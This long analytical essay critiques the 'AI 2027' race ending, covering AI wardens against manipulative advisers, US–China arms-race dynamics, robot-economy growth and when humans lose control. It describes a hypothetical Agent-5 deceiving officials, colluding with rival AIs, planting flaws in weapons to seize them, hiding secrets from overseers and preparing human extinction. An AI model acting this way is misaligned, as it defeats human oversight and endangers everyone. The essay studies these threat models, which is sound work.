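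In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar. They had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with an AI adviser that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, it steered people to the choice that served that goal 65.4% of the time. When a second, weaker AI read the conversation and privately warned the user of any manipulation it detected, the adviser's success rate fell to 30.4%. The warnings also made people about 9 percentage points less likely to make the right decision with an honest adviser.

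Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a smaller benefit in an experiment with 150 people. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of people who followed the AI's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Asking people to write a response to each warning gave no clear extra benefit. Most participants never reported a manipulative message themselves, so warnings may help people who remain bad at spotting manipulation.

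Both tests support Buterin's idea that the protector doesn't have to be as capable as the persuader. But the experimenters were able to choose a protector that wasn't working for the other side. And the protector in *LLM Wardens* saw only the conversation. If Agent-5 tells an official that China would cheat on a treaty, the conversation may contain nothing suspicious, and a loyal AI could help only if it had its own information about China.

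### Who could build a loyal AI?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), an online discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo replies that in the race ending humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. An academic group or a small company might work out how to build a loyal human-level AI in 2028, but that would be too late. OpenBrain and Agent-5 might also sabotage the work with regulations and distractions.

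Kokotajlo challenges Buterin to write his own version of the story. He predicts that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the analysts and when, but says he hopes to be wrong.

His reply is slightly too strong, because AI 2027 describes Agent-2, OpenBrain's model from early 2027, as "mostly aligned", and officials could in principle have used something like it as their analyst. But Buterin imagines an analyst only slightly behind the persuader, and Agent-2 is several generations behind Agent-5. In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment with human users, the protector was about one generation behind the persuader. Much weaker protectors still helped in simulations with AIs playing the users, but none of them faced a superintelligence.

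Lifland thinks Kokotajlo's reply focuses on the wrong ability. He argues that the ability to evaluate an AI's alignment, or find out what goals it really has, matters more in 2028. A loyal analyst is of little use to an official who can't tell it from a disloyal one, and both could have excellent track records. If humans could tell them apart, they could also discover that Agent-5 was working against them.

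To build successors that share their goals, the AIs need a reliable way to check those goals, and they have to hide it from humans, which is difficult. Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably keep the method secret. An AI only somewhat smarter than humans might find this a serious constraint, especially if it had to keep the secret for a long time. Buterin's proposal therefore has a better chance of working if AI progress is slower in the months before superintelligence.

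Other participants disagreed about whether people would build the defences at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked why, if defensive AI can be expected to keep up, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots. The researcher Tom Davidson was more hopeful and suggested that OpenBrain's staff could ask both their AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive technologies. If the AI's list left out a great idea, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that such evidence would be too ambiguous to convince enough people, but conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted Agent-5.

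### Harms expects persuasion to matter more

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks instead that AI 2027 underestimates how well AIs will win people over. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms predicts that AIs at Agent-5's level will use superpersuasion in 2028 to recruit as many people as possible, especially leaders. Harms expects critics of AI to become a minority and then keep quiet for fear of being ostracised. Harms also expects many people to see an AI as a close friend or romantic partner, and most to think of AI as more a solution than a problem. Harms finds it confusing that OpenBrain's approval rating is so low in the scenario, and expects the companies and their models to be better at public relations.

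Harms gives no separate evidence that superpersuasion is possible, but part of this prediction doesn't require it. Once most people support AI, social pressure can silence the remaining critics without changing their minds.

Harms also doesn't make the loss of control depend on superpersuasion. Harms thinks that by the end of 2027, before the superpersuasion begins, it will probably already be too late to stop the AIs, because humans can't coordinate well enough. Proof that no AI could talk a general into treason would therefore refute some of Harms's predictions for 2028, but it wouldn't change the race ending.

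## The US–China arms race as a reason to hand over control

In the race ending, American commanders give Agent-5 a large part in designing, building and running their weapons in 2028 because they want to defend the United States against China. Chinese commanders turn to their own AI to defend against the United States, and no general on either side commits treason.

### What the AIs tell the generals

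In AI 2027, Agent-5's case to the US military has roughly four parts, and the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing:

1. The enemy is using AI to build drones, robots, advanced hypersonic missiles, missile interceptors and the means for a nuclear first strike.
2. Agent-5 can supply weapons that will hold off anything China produces, and there are only months to spare.
3. Humans have to leave the loop, meaning that the weapons no longer wait for a person's approval.
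4. Ordinary factories and regulations are too slow, so the country needs special zones where an AI plans production.

The AI Futures Project doesn't explain the third part in detail. In its scenario, top officers put aside their discomfort, presumably because they expect weapons that need approval to act to lose to weapons that don't.

Speed is a good reason to automate some weapons. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and navies have had guns that can do this automatically for decades. But moving an army takes days or weeks, so speed is a much weaker reason to let an AI decide where to send it. A careful general could therefore let Agent-5 design interceptors and automate only those.

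Even this general would be vulnerable, because Agent-5 would still have designed the interceptors. It could build in flaws that human engineers would miss, as it did with its secure copies, and later use them to take control of the weapons, even if humans were still formally in the loop.

### The security dilemma

Two countries that only want to be safe can still frighten each other into an arms race. Suppose the United States builds interceptors to survive a Chinese missile attack. Chinese leaders see them as preparation for an American attack, because a country that can shoot down retaliatory missiles risks less by striking first. China builds more missiles to get past the interceptors, and American leaders take the new missiles as proof that their fear was justified.

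The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The second condition clearly holds in AI 2027, where the same robots could defend a border or attack across it, and the same factories could make robots or consumer goods.

Accurate information can slow such a race. In AI 2027, however, both sides get much of their information from AIs that want the build-up and have secretly agreed to help each other against the humans. These AIs wouldn't have to exaggerate much, as a simplified version of a model by the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson illustrates. Suppose each country wants 20 units of weapons, plus 0.8 units for every unit it thinks its rival has.

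- If both countries know the truth, they stop at 100 units each, because 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100.
- If both AIs overstate the rival's forces by 10%, they stop at about 167 units each.
- If both AIs overstate them by 25%, each country always wants 20 units more than its rival really has, and the build-up has no stopping point.

Real governments don't follow a fixed formula, and they normally run out of money at some point. But the robot economy makes weapons much cheaper, and a 25% error is small for an estimate of a secret weapons programme.

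AI 2027 doesn't say whether Agent-5's first warnings are true, but they become true because each country responds by building the sort of weapons that the other's AI has warned about. By 2029 both have swarms of poisonous insect-sized drones, bird-sized drones to hunt them, better interceptors, and missiles that are harder to intercept. An official looking back at the 2028 warnings would conclude that Agent-5 had been right and have more reason to trust its next one.

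### The pause that China offers

China tries to get out of the race in August 2027, when it has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and American companies have 70%. It approaches US diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. Some American officials consider what a treaty would look like. They note that large datacentres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties could serve as a starting point, but the US government prefers to extend its lead. It also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese datacentres as a last resort.

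By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. China's General Secretary is afraid because he understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and because Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that the AIs may be misaligned. He then offers unprecedented concessions, but the US President turns them down because America is winning.

The President's reasoning holds only if the country that wins the race controls its AI. If Agent-5 is misaligned, the American lead benefits Agent-5 rather than the United States, and the President has as much reason to stop as the General Secretary does. Even a president who cared only about beating China might have considered the offer, because a pause that inspectors could verify would have preserved the American lead.

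Accepting the treaty might not have saved anyone. AI 2027 doesn't give its terms. If it had stopped companies from training new AIs but let them keep using existing ones, Agent-5 would have stayed in place and advised the President on how to carry it out. To prevent this route to extinction, the treaty would have had to get Agent-5 shut down or isolated quickly, because AI 2027 says humans probably lost their last chance of keeping control a month later.

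In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat put a version of the President's question to US Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027. Douthat asked him in a podcast interview whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might carry on, leaving Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance was thinking of a pause by the United States alone. In the scenario, China asks for a pause by both countries, so his objection would apply only if China cheated. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the objection altogether. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he says the belief that China wouldn't slow down if America did is one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. Neither man can be sure what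 China would do, but a government could learn more by negotiating over inspections.

Vance has also made the first part of Agent-5's argument, so an AI that wanted a build-up would not have to introduce the idea. The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports that he told the radio host Glenn Beck he didn't want Americans to arrive on a future battlefield with muskets and find the Chinese with far better weapons.

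### Military AI by December 2026

The US military was adopting AI quickly by the end of 2026, though no AI had anything like Agent-5's role. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In a public dispute in February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors.

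The fight shows that a company can obstruct the handover, which OpenBrain never does in the story. It also shows that human officials will push hard against limits on military AI even without a superintelligence advising them.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", according to Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 30 November the project's leaders set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October for starting operations, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress,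 but the leaders wrote that if no legislation comes, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The command's job is to get large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons into use, which doesn't by itself mean letting AI choose targets or plan campaigns. But a force with thousands of drones has too few people to steer each one, so such a command would probably have to decide sooner than the rest of the military whether to require human approval.

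After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is the opposite of what happens in the scenario. The agreement is vague, however. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as covering major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

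"Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who approves every strike an AI recommends is still involved. And if each country relied on its own AI to check whether the other was keeping the agreement, either AI could end the agreement with a false report.

International rules are further off. At UN-backed talks in Geneva that ended on 21 November, governments agreed to work on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. The build-up in AI 2027 starts and finishes in less time than they have allowed for drafting one. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and that activists accused the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language. According to activists, armed drones have already chosen and struck targets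 on their own in a few conflicts, but no military has yet used them widely.

China's position looks a little more like the story. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, cited in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic.

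So it is no longer far-fetched that a Chinese leader might be genuinely afraid of misalignment. It is less clear that this fear would lead them to offer major concessions. The *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. A government that shared this view would have less reason to ask for a pause.

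### Slow purchasing, independent spies and nuclear weapons

Military procurement usually takes years. In AI 2027, bureaucracy and procurement slow the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026, yet in 2028 the Pentagon rearms within about a year. The Autonomous Warfare Command needs a year just to begin operating, even though the defense secretary wants it to move fast. But wars have made governments move much faster, and the special zones exist to avoid the usual rules, so a build-up within a few years is believable, though one year still looks very optimistic. A delay wouldn't stop Agent-5 from trying, but it would give people longer to find out what it was doing.

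Intelligence agencies could also contradict Agent-5. American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s faded after spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Satellites would be less useful in 2028, because the factories and drones they found would be real, and the mistake would be about why China was building them.

Human spies are better at finding out what a rival's leaders fear. In 1983 Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, reported that Soviet leaders were truly afraid of a Western first strike, and this may have helped persuade Ronald Reagan to take a softer line. A similar source in Beijing in 2028 could report that Chinese generals were frightened and that their AI was giving them the same warnings that American generals were getting from theirs, which would be close to proof that something was wrong.

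AI 2027 doesn't explain why nobody makes this discovery. It mentions that American wiretaps catch China's last spy at OpenBrain in August 2027, but doesn't say that China catches America's spies. The lack of discovery could be explained if spies' reports reached decision-makers only through summaries that Agent-5 wrote. Still, a few senior officials might expose both AIs by reading the original reports and comparing notes in person.

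A different objection is that China could not win decisively in 2028 just by having better drones, because American submarines could still destroy its cities with nuclear missiles. It would need to find nearly all of the submarines at sea or intercept nearly all of their missiles. As long as it can't, the United States can fall behind in other weapons for a while without being decisively defeated, and Agent-5 is wrong that there are only months to spare.

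I find no answer to this in the scenario beyond the weapons on Agent-5's list.

Interceptors and an AI-assisted first strike are the two things that could make deterrence fail. Officials might think even a 5% chance of losing the ability to retaliate justifies a crash programme.

The Cold War suggests that deterrence doesn't stop governments from building more weapons. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet one at about 40,000, far more than either country needed to destroy the other. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear launch if a first strike had killed its leaders. The Soviets automated much of the process because they feared a surprise attack, but they reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

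Fear of losing deterrence could also disrupt the scenario. On a Lawfare podcast, the writer Robert Wright argues that racing toward superintelligence is dangerously destabilising. A country that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack while it still has one. A war in 2028 would be a catastrophe, but it could also destroy the datacentres and chip factories that the AIs need. The AIs would therefore want both countries to be afraid enough to keep building factories but not so afraid that they start a war, which may be difficult to manage even for a superintelligence with influence on both sides.

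### Would profit build the same factories?

If China had no serious AI programme but Agent-5 was still advising the US government, investors would still want factories that could double their output in a year or less. In AI 2027, Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into the zones, and most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, with only some used for weapons. The zones keep spreading after the two countries make peace in 2029, because the early investors have become trillionaires and everyone else wants to join in.

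The profit motive might get factories and robots built more slowly than an arms race would, since governments would have less reason to waive regulations without a military emergency. But governments would still want the tax revenue, and those that refused the factories would see other places get rich, so the factories and robots could be built without an arms race.

Profit is a poor substitute for the arms race as a reason to give an AI control of the armed forces. A company can make money by selling the Pentagon an AI, but a government with no powerful enemy has little reason to let that AI run its weapons. Agent-5 would then have to find another enemy to warn about, hack into the weapons, or leave the military under human control and risk an order to bomb the datacentres.

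Removing China from the scenario would make the biggest difference in 2027, when the race is the main reason both for keeping Agent-4 and for refusing the pause. Without DeepCent, OpenBrain would still have American competitors, but they are further behind and the US government can order them to stop. In the slowdown ending, the government comes close to doing this when it uses emergency powers to shut down their most advanced projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. But even in 2027, rivalry with China doesn't determine the decision, since DeepCent is just as close behind in the slowdown ending and the committee still votes to slow down and reassess.

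## Special economic zones and the robot economy

By 2028 Agent-5 advises the US government and helps run its weapons, but people still make the chips, generate the electricity and repair the datacentres that Agent-5 needs. If it killed everyone then, it would soon stop working too. In the race ending, it solves this problem by building a second economy, staffed by robots, that can keep going without people.

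### What an AI needs people for

If everyone died tomorrow, gas-fired power stations would run out of fuel or shut down after faults that nobody fixed, and much of the grid would probably fail within days. Datacentres would switch to backup generators, which usually have enough diesel for a day or two. Even an AI with its own solar farm would need new chips as the old ones failed over the following years. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers to build them.

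Agent-5's goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, so it can't kill everyone while Agent-4 depends on people for electricity. AIs with goals like this have to become independent of human labour first, or else keep at least some people alive to work for them. An AI that didn't care about surviving could kill everyone even if it still depended on human labour.

Most workers serve other people, as teachers, cooks, nurses or shop assistants, and an AI with no people to look after wouldn't need to replace them. On the day everyone dies, it needs only enough robots and power stations to keep its datacentres running, and enough spare chips to last until it can make its own. It would also have every mine, warehouse and power station that people left behind.

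An AI that relied on spare chips might fail to get chipmaking working in time. The AIs in AI 2027 avoid such risks. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed, because by colonising space a few years later it would lose only a tiny share of the resources it could eventually reach. So it builds far more than the minimum before anyone dies.

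### Inside the zones

China opened its first special economic zones, including Shenzhen, in 1980 to attract foreign investors with lower taxes and looser rules. The American and Chinese zones in AI 2027 go much further. They are exempt from most regulation, and an AI decides what each factory makes and where the materials go.

At first the zones depend heavily on human workers. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay and shares in the projects. Agent-5 directs every detail of their construction work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, which overlay instructions on what the wearer sees. The workers couldn't build the factories without this guidance, because Agent-5's designs are generations ahead of anything they know.

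The plan is to convert existing factories to make robots that are better and cheaper than today's. These robots help build more efficient factories, which make more advanced robots, and so on. The model for this is the conversion of American car factories to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. The AI Futures Project assumes that a million superintelligences could organise the new conversion about five times faster, a guess it considers reasonable but very uncertain.

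By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. They still buy materials and equipment from the ordinary economy. This trade matters most early on, when there is plenty to buy and the robots can't yet make much for themselves. Once the robot economy is as large as the human one, it has to find its own raw materials and energy, but by then its factories have made huge numbers of mining robots and solar panels. In late 2029, one of the few useful things people can still do for it is collect old equipment and sell it as scrap.

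### Why the growth might be so fast

The world economy doubles about every 20 years, and even China's took most of a decade at its fastest. AI 2027 says that the robot economy would double in about a year if it were completely on its own, and faster while it can trade with people. The AI Futures Project also says that growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, over a few years. Dividing 20 years by 32 gives a doubling time of between seven and eight months.

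The group's main argument for numbers like these is a calculation about Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. The factory has about 1.6 times the floor area of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons, so the factory probably weighs well under a million tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. If a factory can produce more than its own weight in complicated machinery in a year, perhaps an economy of robots and factories could copy itself in less than a year.

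This is suggestive, but producing a factory's weight in cars is different from building another factory. Tesla also buys steel, glass, batteries and chips from other companies, so a robot economy would have to copy those companies' factories too, and the mines and power stations that supply them.

The AI Futures Project also argues that a year could be a dramatic underestimate. Some plants and insects double their numbers in weeks, and bacteria do it in hours. The group imagines an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the entire ocean in two months. The arithmetic is right, since a patch of one square centimetre would need about 62 doublings to cover the ocean, which would take 31 days if it never ran short of light or nutrients. But the alga is only an example of what may be physically possible, and it would grow hundreds of times faster than the economy in the AI 2027 story.

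For a fuller argument, the group refers readers to the research organisation Forethought. Its *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides such an explosion into three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the whole system can copy itself about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. The zones of 2028 are in the first stage and moving into the second.

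*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, August 2026) gives a more careful estimate, based on the US government's input–output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. This avoids the problem with the car factory, because the tables include its suppliers, and their suppliers in turn. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that if machines did all the work and most of the output went into building more machines, these industries could double in size about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

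Economies don't grow like this today because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that built twice as many factories would have no one to work in the new ones, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace things that wear out. Robots would remove this limit. Binder's calculation requires only AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, without new science or superintelligence. Reinvesting half of the output instead of nearly all of it would still double the economy every 20 months.

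Binder's estimate therefore supports the AI Futures Project's figure of about a year for a robot economy without outside help. The faster figure of seven to eight months requires something extra, such as better technology or a lot of help from the human economy.

### From a million a month to mid-2030

AI 2027 doesn't say how many robots exist when everyone dies, but it gives enough information for a rough calculation. Assume that output starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every T months. After t months, the zones are making 2^(t/T) million robots a month. Adding up this output over the 18 months to mid-2030 gives the total:

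robots built, in millions = (T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(18/T) − 1)

With a doubling time of six months, output doubles three times, so the last bracket is 8 − 1 = 7. Since ln 2 is about 0.693, the result is (6 / 0.693) × 7, or about 61 million robots.

| Doubling time | Monthly output in mid-2030 | Robots built since the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.8 million | 32 million |
| 7.6 months | 5.2 million | 46 million |
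| 6 months | 8 million | 61 million |
| 3 months | 64 million | 273 million |

These totals exclude the robots from 2028 and include any that break. They are also based on the assumption that robot production grows at the same rate as the rest of the robot economy.

Even 273 million robots would number less than 8% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion human workers. A robot working around the clock puts in about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so at human speed these robots would do the work of a little over a billion people.

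But the AI doesn't have to replace the whole workforce. The United States employs about 13 million people in manufacturing, and 32 million robots working day and night would provide about ten times as many hours of labour. Whether they could run mines, power stations and chip factories depends less on how many robots there are than on whether they can do every essential job, such as repairing chip-printing machines.

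The calculation fits badly with the story's claim that by early 2030 factories and robots have filled large parts of the ocean. A robot factory might make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, about the rate at which a car factory makes cars. At that rate, even the 64 million robots a month in the last row of the table would need only about 800 square kilometres of factory floor, roughly the area of New York City. Mines, steelworks and solar farms take up far more room than assembly lines, but even a tenth of the ocean is 36 million square kilometres, nearly four times the area of the United States. Covering that area with solar farms would generate roughly a hundred times as much electricity as the world uses now, while an economy that doubles every seven or eight months grows only about ninefold in two years.

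So the ocean claim needs much faster growth than the authors describe elsewhere. The AI's independence doesn't depend on this claim, because a robot economy that fitted inside Texas could also keep the datacentres running. The claim matters more to whether the AI would kill people for their land.

### How many robots there are now

Whether a million robots a month is a lot depends on what counts as a robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones in 2025, which is already about four million a month.

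The robots that matter for independence are those that can do people's work in factories, mines and building sites. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. A million a month would be about 20 times that rate. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 of the 2025 total and that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5–10% a year until 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements.

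Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone and over 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and an estimate of more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report with a still higher figure. On any of these counts, production would have to rise more than a hundredfold to match AI 2027. If Counterpoint's third-quarter figure doubled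 every six months, the trend from 2022 to 2025, production would reach a million a month around the middle of 2030.

That trend may not last. Denain and Rivière point out that fast growth is easier from a tiny base, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Eastmoney reports that most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that serve the public in places like parks and shops. That work is very different from running a copper mine.

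### Factories, gearboxes and electricity

Denain and Rivière asked how quickly production could grow if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work and everyone wanted them. They think 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million is plausible. AI 2027 has production reaching 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. If most of them were humanoids, production would have to rise about sixtyfold during 2028. The fastest growth among the historical cases in Denain and Rivière's report was less than fivefold a year, for American synthetic rubber in the Second World War.

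Time is a bigger obstacle to mass-producing humanoid robots than factory space or labour. A new factory takes 6–9 months to build in China at best and over two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car factory takes 6–10 months, so the conversions would have to start by spring 2028 to produce many robots that year. Making twelve million humanoids a year would take up about as much space as one in seven of the world's car factories. The report estimates that factories for ten million a year would need only about 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them.

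The supply of gearboxes also limits production. Each major joint of a humanoid needs a high-precision gearbox, or reducer, which turns the fast, weak spin of a motor into a slow, strong movement. Even if robot makers bought every suitable gearbox in the world, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The robot production in AI 2027 would require about 24 times as many gearboxes. Denain and Rivière consider a 10–30-fold increase plausible by 2030, not by the end of 2028.

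These estimates assume ordinary engineers and managers are in charge. The report deliberately leaves out superintelligent planning and mostly sets aside robots that build other robots, both of which AI 2027 relies on. Agent-5 could design a robot that needs fewer gearboxes, find idle machine tools, and fix a production line in minutes instead of weeks, but it would have more trouble speeding up physical processes such as concrete setting. A million useful robots a month by the end of 2028 therefore looks very optimistic even with a superintelligence in charge, but the same figure looks believable in the early 2030s.

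Alexander, writing for Astral Codex Ten, separates limits on how fast AIs get smarter from limits on how fast they can automate the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. AI 2027 mainly disputes the limits on how fast AIs get smarter. Its AIs become superintelligent using existing factories, so if construction were slow, Agent-5 would be just as intelligent but would depend on people for longer. The sceptical essay *Even God Can't Skip the Bureaucrats* raises the same issue when it asks whether a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could make robots as quickly as it updates its software, which it almost certainly couldn't.

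Raw materials seem a weaker objection. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's model, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown several times over, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligences to find new places to mine, including on the seabed, before the robot economy outgrows the existing mines.

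Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. AI 2027 allows only two years between the start of the build-out and human extinction. If each robot drew 500 watts, 61 million of them would use less than 1% of the world's electricity, but making steel, aluminium and chips would take far more. Slow growth in generation would hold back the economy that AI 2027 describes, but an AI could keep itself running on a fraction of today's supply, especially once humans were no longer using any.

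### Can machines do all the work?

All these growth estimates depend on AI being able to control machines as skilfully as people do. Binder argues that the hardware has long been good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. If a machine can do skilled work with a person at the controls, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to take the person's place. By 2026, AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

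Tadepalli doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, because mastering fields other than programming may depend on data nobody can collect quickly. This objection has some merit for physical work, since an AI can practise programming millions of times a day but can't practise repairing a turbine nearly as often. The zones would help, since Agent-5 could watch through the glasses of everyone working there and learn from their mistakes. A few jobs might still be hard to automate, but Binder argues that if people had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

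That is a good reply to doubts about the growth rate, but not to doubts about the extinction. If one task in 20 still needs a person, the AI has a strong reason to keep people alive, however many robots it has. Extinction requires robots to do every job the AI depends on, including the rare and awkward ones.

In comments for MIRI, Harms argues that AI 2027 puts too much emphasis on humanoid robots, because billions of humans already have that shape and follow instructions well. A superintelligence designing a body from scratch might prefer a small one with long arms, or one with four legs and wheels for feet. Harms expects a few humanoids for special purposes.

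This is probably right about a mature robot economy, but humanoids have an advantage early on. An AI that can mass-produce only a few designs would benefit from one that can do many jobs, and a humanoid can use stairs, tools and control panels made for people. This would also help if everyone died and the AI had to operate what they left behind. The AI Futures Project describes a "variety of robots", and its argument doesn't depend on their shape. Four-legged robots need fewer small precision gearboxes, so if Harms is right, production could grow somewhat faster than estimated for humanoids.

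### Would people accept the zones?

In AI 2027, new zones open around the world in late 2029 and are "not a hard sell", because early investors in the old ones have become trillionaires. Real voters have been much less welcoming to data centres. On 3 November 2026, ten US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against the data centres in all but one.

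*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Voters worry about water, electricity, noise and land use. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A Gallup poll cited in the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* found that 71% of people opposed AI data centres in their area.

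A zone full of factories would be noisier and dirtier than a data centre. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Higher prices would probably make the zones less popular. The creation of a few trillionaires is unlikely to win over people living nearby, since investors in AI companies have already become extremely rich and voters in 2026 still rejected data centres.

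Unlike data centres, the early zones offer many well-paid jobs. By late 2029 most of those jobs are gone, but the robot economy pays for a generous basic income for people everywhere. This income seems to explain their consent better than the investors' fortunes do. AI 2027 also assumes that the AIs have captured governments and the media by then, so the zones may not need to be popular.

Local votes can move a project without stopping it. The Week's *The data center backlash* concludes that construction is unlikely to halt because too many officials want a share of the estimated $1 trillion that six technology companies are due to spend on data centres in 2027. Binder similarly argues that if one state bans robots, the factories will move to a neighbouring state, and that a country that bans them will see another get rich instead. The US government also owns more than a quarter of the country's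 land, much of it far from any town, and could put the first zones there, citing national security.

Harms doubts the zones for the opposite reason, and suggests that a superintelligence might persuade people to let it build wherever it likes. The votes of 2026 make it hard to believe that an AI with ordinary powers of persuasion could do this, but either way Agent-5 could do without the zones. It could work through a few cooperative countries instead, or apply for ordinary permits and build more slowly. If any of these took until 2035, an AI that puts reliability before speed could wait, as long as nobody switched it off in the meantime.

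## When humans can no longer reverse course

The AI Futures Project thinks that humans probably lost control of their future at the end of December 2027, before the first robot factory opened. But Agent-5 needs years to make human workers unnecessary, and for much of that time somebody could still cut the power to its datacentres. "Losing control" can refer to several moments, and in the race ending the earliest and latest are more than two years apart.

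### Takeover, deaths and the point of no return

The deaths are the easiest event to date, because nearly everyone dies in mid-2030. A takeover happens when AIs openly hold political power, give people orders and have the only effective armed force. The point of no return is the moment after which humans have no realistic chance of regaining control, whether or not they know it. A canoe on a fast river passes its point of no return above the waterfall, where the current becomes too strong to paddle against.

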